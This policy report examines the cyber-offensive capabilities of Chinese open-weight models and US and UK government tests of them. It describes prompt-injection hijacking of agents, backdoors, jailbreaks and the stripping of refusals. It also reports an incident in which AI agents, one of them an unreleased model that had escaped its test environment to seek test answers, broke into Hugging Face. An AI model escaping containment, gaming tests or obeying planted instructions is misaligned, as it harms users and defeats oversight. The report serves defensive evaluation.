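# Offensive capabilities of foreign-developed AI models and the case for monitoring them

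## How a foreign-developed AI model could harm businesses and governments at home

A foreign-developed AI model is one whose developer falls under another country's jurisdiction, wherever the model runs. Most of the literature on such models comes from the United States and Britain and concerns China, whose developers release some of the strongest models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek (from the company of the same name), GLM (from Z.ai) and Kimi (from Moonshot AI). These models can write software, look for mistakes in other people's software and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Programmers use these abilities every day, but an intruder can also use them to break into a bank or a ministry.

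In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that because American developers lead, the dangers in their best models show what foreign adversaries will soon have, according to a passage quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The plan also asked government testers to examine adversaries' AI systems already in use in the American economy and look for backdoors in them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The American government uses "adversary" to mean a country it treats as a strategic opponent. Chinese authorities also warn about American models.

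### The argument

Underneath the policy language lies a short argument:

1. Some foreign-developed models can attack computer systems, or help a person do so.
2. Nobody at home can stop that use once the model is out of its developer's hands.
3. Businesses and public bodies at home have weaknesses that such attacks can reach.

So somebody at home should measure what these models can do, and keep measuring as developers release new ones.

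In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the standards institute NIST, is responsible for monitoring foreign-developed models. Its remit covers adversary systems, their spread in the United States and any backdoors in them, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023 and has about eight times the budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

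Measuring a model's capabilities only helps if someone can act on the result in time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a capability lag of four to seven months on hacking tests between the release of a leading model that its developer keeps on its own servers and the release of a downloadable one that performs equally well. UK AISI treats that lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest American models to find and repair weaknesses before the same skill is available to everybody. A browser maker can ship a fix to most of its users in that time, but a municipal water company with old control software may not yet know which of its machines need one.

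Few people dispute that weakly defended organisations are at risk, mostly because a defender has to protect its whole network while an attacker needs only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study of how AI shifts the balance between attack and defence, points out that the defender also has to spend more on AI. The best results increasingly take a lot of computing, which a defender has to pay for across the whole network, while an attacker can spend the money on one promising part of it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* identifies municipal water systems and electric utilities as organisations that will need outside money, expertise and free tools. Attackers have also broken into South Korean banks, although banks have far more to spend.

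The other two premises, about what the models can do and who can stop them, are where the disagreement lies.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A model is at bottom a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs come out right. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, divides models by who holds those numbers. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret and sells access through a chat window or a programming interface, so every request passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, or train it further, without asking. (Open-source models, in the strict sense, come with the full training procedure as well; hardly anything in this debate turns on that.)

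Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights and run others on their own servers. They train the model to refuse requests for, say, ransomware, and those refusals remain when someone downloads it. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to anyone who runs a copy elsewhere. The developer also loses the ability to withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards after someone finds a weakness. UK AISI calls these losses permanent. According to Rescorla, a fairly simple round of extra training removes the refusals with little loss of ability, and "uncensored" versions of the popular open-weight models already circulate.

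Closed models can also be misused through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. Researchers have got past refusals even by writing the request as verse. In tests summarised by the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. But the developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by banning suspicious accounts and fixing the vulnerability. It can also offer the model's most dangerous capabilities only to vetted customers, as SC Media reports OpenAI and Anthropic doing for security work. Governments can restrict access to closed models too. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, because of what Mythos could do in an attack. Such an order could not remove access to an open-weight model already downloaded to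 thousands of private disks.

Whether a model can be controlled after release depends on whether its weights are open, not on which country developed it. An American open-weight model would be just as impossible to recall as a Chinese one. A closed Chinese model would remain under its developer's control, but that developer would be a company in Beijing or Hangzhou with no duty to answer the FBI. Openness and nationality overlap in practice because the most capable open-weight models happen to be Chinese.

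Open weights also have advantages, which UK AISI lists before the risks. An organisation can run the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work and pays only for the computing. The developer cannot quietly change or retire the version it relies on. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires the weights.

### Three routes to harm

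Talk of "the threat from Chinese AI" tends to merge three different ways of getting hurt, and they call for different evidence.

One way a foreign-developed model could cause harm is that an attacker of any nationality uses it. A ransomware gang can use tools from any country, and an American criminal can download Kimi as easily as a Russian one. The attack can happen whether or not anyone in China wants it to. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, classes this as "proxy empowerment", although that term suggests more intent than is necessary. An attacker who runs the model independently has to find hardware and, in Rescorla's estimate, accept results slightly behind those of the best closed models. Testing for this risk means measuring how well the published model can carry out attacks once someone has removed its refusals.

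A foreign state can also use the model itself. Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and a state agency could ask a developer for an unreleased version that no outsider has tested. Tests of published models therefore show only the minimum capability such an agency might have. However, state hackers were already capable without these models, and a group that was probably Chinese has already run a largely automated spying campaign using an American model. Anthropic caught that group because the requests went through Anthropic. *Red Lines* infers that if the same people ran a Chinese model on their own machines, no American company would see them at work. That loss of visibility may add as much harm as any increase in the hackers' skill.

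The remaining route to harm does not require an attacker to operate the model. A domestic company that builds a product on a foreign model inherits the model's flaws. The most common worry is agent hijacking. An agent is a model with tools, such as access to email or files, that keeps working until it has reached a goal. An attacker can plant instructions in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. For example, an employee could ask an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message could tell it to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the message as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction in the message.

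Backdoors are rarer than ordinary flaws and harder to find. Rescorla gives the example of a programming model that writes insecure code only when it is working for particular organisations. Nobody can detect such a backdoor by inspecting the model's weights, and ordinary testing would probably miss it. War on the Rocks warns that firms that build on Chinese models without independent checks inherit any backdoor along with the ordinary flaws.

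If a company runs a foreign model on its own machines, its data stays at home and the developer cannot alter the model's behaviour remotely. Local hosting therefore prevents some of the worst scenarios, but it does not fix flaws in the weights themselves. Hijacking, the best-documented of these flaws, is not unique to foreign models. Rescorla holds that any language model that reads untrusted text is open to it, and that nobody yet knows a robust defence. The useful comparison is how much more easily one model can be hijacked than another, which testers can measure.

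Banning domestic companies from using Chinese models would keep them from inheriting those models' flaws, but it would not hinder either kind of attacker. Rescorla thinks restricting the models' availability would not stop criminals either, because capable models are already widespread and illicit users will get them from countries without such restrictions.

### How an attack on a network runs, and what an agent can do of it

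Attacks on company networks tend to go through the same stages, which security teams list in standard frameworks such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. The intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder then gets in with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. The first machine rarely holds what the intruder is after, and the intruder usually has only limited rights on it. The intruder therefore tries to gain an administrator's powers (privilege escalation) and collects passwords and digital keys stored in files and memory. The intruder uses these to log in to neighbouring machines, a step called lateral movement, while keeping a hidden channel open for commands. In the last stage, the intruder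 carries out the attack's actual purpose, such as copying a customer database out of the network or encrypting it for ransom.

As of February 2026, the evidence suggested that AI could help at many of these points but could not link them together without human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing signs that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real operations. But according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, agents working alone ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple mistakes.

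In July, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts public AI models and datasets, and carried out most of the stages of the attack over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run the attacker's code on one of its machines. The agents then gained control of the underlying server, harvested credentials and moved into several internal clusters. They worked through many short-lived computing environments and kept shifting their command channel between public services. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events.

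An agent can now carry out every stage of an attack from entry onwards, or at least has done so once against a real target. The case is limited evidence about foreign models because the models involved were American: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, which had escaped from a test environment. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that they were looking for information that would help them pass their tests. The case supports the argument's first premise only if the capability lag between American and foreign models holds. In UK AISI's tests that summer, the best open-weight model then available got only part of the way through a simulated company network by itself.

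In this incident, the defenders used the foreign model. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the log with closed models, the providers' safeguards blocked them, because a request full of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an investigator or an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left their systems.

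Sherman takes this as a warning against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. That seems right as an objection to a ban, which would have denied an American company the tool that worked. But the tool may not have had to be Chinese. The company needed a capable model that would run in-house and not refuse, and Rescorla thinks Western governments and companies could readily produce one. The episode does not count against measurement either. Sherman asks for more empirical testing of both countries' models, for attack as well as defence, which is close to what the argument for monitoring recommends.

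### Two meanings of "model vulnerability"

Proposals to study the "vulnerabilities" of foreign models can mean two nearly opposite things. The word usually means flaws that endanger the model's own users, such as a tendency to follow planted instructions or a backdoor that affects the code it writes. Companies that have built on the model need to know about these flaws.

Attackers who use an AI agent are also exposed to its vulnerabilities. An agent that breaks into a network has to read what it finds there, such as file names, error messages and internal documents, and the defender wrote all of this text or could have. Because the text is untrusted, it could be used to hijack the agent. A defender who knew which phrases disrupt a given model could plant them around the network to stall the agent or send it after worthless files. The defender would therefore benefit from finding such a vulnerability,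 and would lose that benefit if the developer fixed it.

The same flaw will often make a model unreliable both for businesses and for the intruders who attack them. A model that easily follows planted instructions is a poor choice for either, so a single hijacking test gives some evidence about both. But the case for publishing the results differs. A company benefits from a public warning that its email agent can be turned against it, while a trick for derailing an intruder's agent is most useful before intruders learn of it, because anyone who holds the weights can try to train the weakness away. CNAS wants part of the testing of Chinese models to be classified, and work on such tricks would fit better there than in a public report.

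## DeepSeek: the first United States government tests of Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed well on hard problems and had cost little to train. Three months later the House of Representatives' select committee on China called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee said that the DeepSeek app sent Americans' chats to servers in China and that its answers followed Chinese censorship law. It also said that the company had very likely copied abilities from American models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation, and that it appeared to use Nvidia chips that need a licence for export to China.

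None of these grounds concerns the model's ability to attack other people's networks, and the first does not apply if a user downloads the weights and runs the model locally. The committee asked federal agencies to monitor Chinese progress in AI and prepare for an adversary's use of the technology, and it wanted to bar the government from buying Chinese models. But most of its evidence was about the company and its app, so the models still needed to be tested.

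### What the Action Plan asked for

That job went to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute of the Biden administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 by restructuring the institute, according to the House Science Committee (2026). A month later, the AI Action Plan gave it two tasks concerning foreign models, both reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan.

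Under the plan's chapter on national security, CAISI was to look for flaws and backdoors in adversaries' AI, assess any "malign foreign influence" that came with its use, compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and judge the state of the international competition. Under free speech, it was to test leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate". The State and Commerce Departments had already begun asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, according to a government memo described in Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025).

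One small office therefore had to test for security flaws, check for propaganda and track how American models compared with a commercial rival's. Much of the later dispute over its work comes from combining these three tasks.

### The September 2025 evaluation

CAISI published its DeepSeek results on 30 September 2025. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by any government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. Three of the American models were closed (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4) and one was open-weight (OpenAI's gpt-oss).

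The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. CAISI (2025) later reprinted the scores, without GPT-5-mini's, when it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string of text. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

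| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |

CAISI reviewed test transcripts and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if each instance were worth a whole puzzle, the three would account for only 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33-point lead over V3.1.

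The gpt-oss row matters more for the argument about foreign attackers. gpt-oss beat every DeepSeek model on both hacking tests, and anyone could download it. A criminal choosing a free model in September 2025 based on these scores would have picked the American one. The results show that DeepSeek's models could do some offensive work, but they give little reason to think that DeepSeek had given attackers a new capability.

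### How the hijacking and jailbreak tests worked

The security findings drew more attention. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials.

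*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published earlier in the year, explains how CAISI builds such tests. It started from AgentDojo, a public test kit from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack channel and a bank. In each scenario the agent receives an ordinary job from its user, but the emails or files it has to read contain an instruction to do something else. If the agent carries out the planted task, the testers count a hijack. CAISI added harsher planted tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The harms it reported for DeepSeek resemble these tasks, so the September tests probably grew out of the same set-up.

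Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives one of the underlying rates: R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Those two numbers are more useful to a company choosing a model than the multiple of 12, which depends heavily on how low the American rate is.

That rate depends on who is attacking. In CAISI's earlier experiments, the best known attack hijacked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. After a team from CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for that model, the rate rose to 81%. Twelve times any rate above about 8% is more than 100%, so a ratio like the one CAISI reported would be impossible with attacks that strong.

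The ranking may well hold despite them, though. More than 400 people later made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in a public contest, which CAISI helped to analyse. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. A business that swaps DeepSeek for an American model still faces a risk of hijacking, though a smaller one.

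CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests and counted how many each model answered. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, and the American reference models answered 8%. Cisco had found a similar result in early 2025 with its own prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time.

The 94% jailbreak rate matters to a company that offers a DeepSeek chatbot to the public, and for casual misuse through somebody else's service. It has almost no bearing on a competent ransomware gang, because anyone who hosts the model can get past its refusals anyway, as CAISI acknowledged in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2.

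### Cost and politics

DeepSeek was known partly for being cheap, which CAISI also disputed. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek to reach a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. DeepSeek's listed prices were low, but according to Ticong, the advantage shrank once the testers counted retries and tool calls.

On politics, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The absolute rates were modest. Ticong reports that in one dataset such narratives appeared in 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30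 to 60% of them, compared with 0 to 3% for Western models. These results are evidence of censorship, but they have no bearing on the models' offensive capabilities.

### The charge of politics

When Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake because he makes "uncensored" versions of open models, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

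He mainly objects that CAISI conflated the risks of using DeepSeek's app with those of running a downloaded copy. He is right that these risks differ and that they were conflated in the public alarm over DeepSeek. But his objection weakens the warnings based on the tests more than the test results themselves. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights locally (it can't have done so for the closed American models), so the hijacking and censorship results also apply to a downloaded copy.

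Hartford also objects that the comparison left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon. He suspects that including them would have shown that open models in general have weak safeguards. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak". But the headline security figures pool the American models, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from openness and how much from DeepSeek. I think this is his best point, and testing a wider set of open models would have answered it.

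He also notes that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware. This is true of the published findings, and it matters because many people took the announcement to mean the opposite. But backdoors are hard to find, so the lack of evidence does not show that the models have none.

CAISI's staff were much more careful than Commerce Secretary Lutnick in describing the results. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that they called the results preliminary, wrote that their measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and declined to assert any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general". Lutnick claimed almost exactly what they had declined to claim, and he generalised from one company's models to all foreign AI, which no test of DeepSeek could support. The measurements are better supported than his claims, because Cisco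 and the PNAS Nexus researchers got similar results and had no trade policy to promote.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI judged the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, one of the two hacking benchmarks. On the other, CVE-Bench, Kimi solved 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7% and also passed gpt-oss, so a Chinese model now led the downloadable models in CAISI's comparison.

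Few people had adopted Kimi a month after its release. It had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. CAISI was impressed by the number of Chinese companies now working at this level, which makes it harder to keep watch by following DeepSeek alone. Kimi agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi or the next DeepSeek model, although such results were the September 2025 findings that most concerned businesses.

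### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model it had tested and that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

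CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, and combined the scores on a statistical scale that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The results for V4 Pro and two American models, in percentages of tasks solved, were these:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
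| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI's results support DeepSeek's claim in science and mathematics, where V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests and scores one point lower on the fifth. V4 Pro falls behind in hacking, software and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. If it had averaged the nine tests instead, mathematics, which has three of them, would have counted for more and the gap would presumably look smaller.

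CAISI attributes the disagreement mainly to which tests each side used. The three on which V4 Pro did worst (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) do not appear in DeepSeek's technical report. A developer can pick benchmarks on which its model does well, whereas CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing any results. Public test questions can also leak into training data and inflate a score. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, is CAISI's own and unpublished, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are kept mostly private. Hartford had fairly objected that outsiders can't reproduce secret benchmarks, but V4 Pro's results show why evaluators use them. Leakage can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because CAISI drew the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond from an existing training platform at Arizona State University, and V4 Pro still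 did poorly on them.

A faulty set-up could have produced the same pattern. To check for that, CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

The eight-month lag is at best a rough guide to the risk of attacks. Only one of the nine benchmarks tested hacking, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a sample of its 285 puzzles. Each attempt also had a fixed computing budget, which a patient attacker could exceed. Because CAISI had replaced the hacking tests it used in 2025, the published scores can't show directly how much DeepSeek's hacking ability had grown since V3.1. UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is more relevant because it is based only on hacking tests.

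The cost finding had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. DeepSeek had made less progress on safeguards. *Security Stress Test*, an analysis from the research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every harmful request stated plainly, but low-skill attackers got past the refusals 98 to 100% of the time. One jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

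That June it became doubtful that the public would keep seeing such evaluations. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities, and a week later the press reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI continue, saying the DeepSeek work helped businesses choose a model (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI later published an assessment of at least one more Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June.

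## GLM-5.2: how a foreign model's hacking ability is measured

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, in Beijing in 2019. CAISI finished testing the model 22 days after its release and published its findings on 17 July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It places the model level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then, and level in hacking with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

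CAISI had to decide how to run the model, which tasks to give it and how to convert the scores into a date. Each decision could have changed the result.

### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, rather than querying the model through Z.ai or another hosting company. A hosting company can add filters or serve an altered copy, and CAISI warns that testing through one may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Self-hosting also gives testers the same access as an attacker who has downloaded the weights, and it keeps unpublished test questions off the developer's machines.

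CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. It chose this version because Z.ai seems to serve the same one to its own customers. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and checked its set-up against the developer's published scores. The scores matched on both tests it used, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). Both tests ask short questions with definite answers, so the check would miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of commands in a long hacking run.

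CAISI then separately tested GLM-5.2's capability (how well it hacks), agent security (how easily an outsider can hijack an agent built on it) and safeguards (which harmful requests it refuses). For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models without their usual filters, because it couldn't measure a model's skill if a filter blocked the attempt. For the security and safeguard tests, it used the public versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 ran without outside filters in all the tests, as it would on a private machine.

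### ExploitBench and CTF-Archive

The harder of the two hacking tests, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 runs on billions of devices and is hard to exploit. Its developers have surrounded it with layers of protection, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. Google has already repaired all 41, so the model gets an old, vulnerable version of V8, along with the patch (the code change that fixed the flaw), and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

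Many earlier tests counted a crash as success. But crashing a browser is a long way from taking it over, so Lee and Brumley split the work into 16 capability flags, grouped in five stages:

| Stage | Flags | What the model has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Its code runs the function and the lines that the patch changed |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | The old version crashes or misbehaves where the repaired one does not |
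| Control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | It can locate and forge V8's internal objects, and read and write within the area that V8 fences off |
| Get out of the sandbox | 5 | It can find where the program's parts sit in memory, and read and write anywhere in the program |
| Take control | 2 | It can redirect the program to an address it didn't know in advance, and run code of its own |

An ordinary program, not an AI judge, grades the submissions. To test an exploit that is supposed to read any part of memory, the grader puts a random number in a random location and has the exploit fetch it. The grader does this three times, with a new number and location each time, and awards the flag only if the exploit succeeds every time. An exploit that relies on a memory address copied from a write-up therefore fails. In Lee and Brumley's experiments, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses and none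 earned credit.

CAISI reports the share of all flags that a model captured. This share is easy to misread because every flag counts equally and the first ones are very easy to capture. Reaching a flaw mostly takes reading the patch, and all nine models in Lee and Brumley's experiments did so for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. A model that reached every flaw and did nothing more would score 12.5%, and one that also captured every flag for triggering the flaws, but got no further, would score 31%.

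CTF-Archive, the set of puzzles CAISI had already given DeepSeek V4 Pro, is simpler. The puzzles come from a training platform's public archive, which pwn.college's *CTF Archive* describes as a collection of challenges from past competitions. Each puzzle is scored as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit.

These were the results, in percentages:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
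| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 came last on both, by a wider margin on exploits. It averaged about 3.4 flags per flaw, compared with 9.2 for Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model available only to selected partners. That average could come from modest progress on every flaw or deep progress on a few, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 ever completed an exploit. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, never escaped the sandbox in Lee and Brumley's experiments, while Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

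*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published six days after the GLM-5.2 report, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench instead of the earlier 21.4%, without explaining the change. The difference is nearly three times the margin of 0.9 points in the first report. It could come from new runs or from a different way of combining repeated runs. Lee and Brumley credit a model with everything it achieved in any of three runs, which yields a higher figure than an average. GLM-5.2 ranks last among the four models with either score, but gaps of two or three points on this test don't mean much.

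ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a published fix into an attack on people who haven't installed it yet, so it is most relevant to organisations that update slowly. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can do all of an attacker's work. The models don't have to discover the flaws, and Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit could evade security software or work on a machine whose exact version of V8 is unknown.

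### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Two percentages per model aren't enough to rank models over time, because CAISI has changed its hacking tests since 2025. Older models have scores on Cybench and CVE-Bench, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score on ExploitBench. To compare models scored on different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

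Here the models are the students. Each model has one number for its ability and each task has one for its difficulty, and only the distance between the two matters:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model's estimated ability goes up if it solves tasks that most others fail, and a task's estimated difficulty goes down if weak models solve it. Because many models have tried some of the same tasks, a model can be placed on the same scale as the others without taking every test.

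The 400 in the formula only sets the size of a point, so that a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, another model 100 points above it has odds about 1.78 times as high (the fourth root of ten). It succeeds 1.78 times for each failure, or 64% of the time. A model 400 points above the first would have odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. A 100-point lead adds less when success is already likely, raising a 90% chance only to about 94%.

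In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used a scale that combined all five fields, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking alone. On its plot of those scores by release date, GLM-5.2 is about level with Opus 4.6.

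All this assumes that a task is equally hard for every model and that hacking is a single skill, but neither is quite true. Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a practitioner's blog post, describes ten break-in exercises that V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 approached differently. Together they did as well as Opus 4.7, because one could find and exploit flaws that the other missed. Part of that gain may come from the pair's doubled computing budget. Still, an attacker can run two models, and a scale that gives each model one number can't show what they would achieve together.

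### Resistance to hijacking, and what the model refuses

CAISI again used a simulated office to test agent security. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each model, it picked the attack that worked best on a practice set, as a real attacker would, and used it in the scored test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

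CAISI also had an automated system invent new attacks for each model and improve them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the search used only one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 is still a marked improvement on DeepSeek's R1-0528 from the year before, which suggests that weak security is not a fixed property of Chinese models. The improvement helps both companies that build on GLM-5.2 and intruders who use it, because their agents become harder to derail.

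CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 worked for up to 300 turns and never refused.

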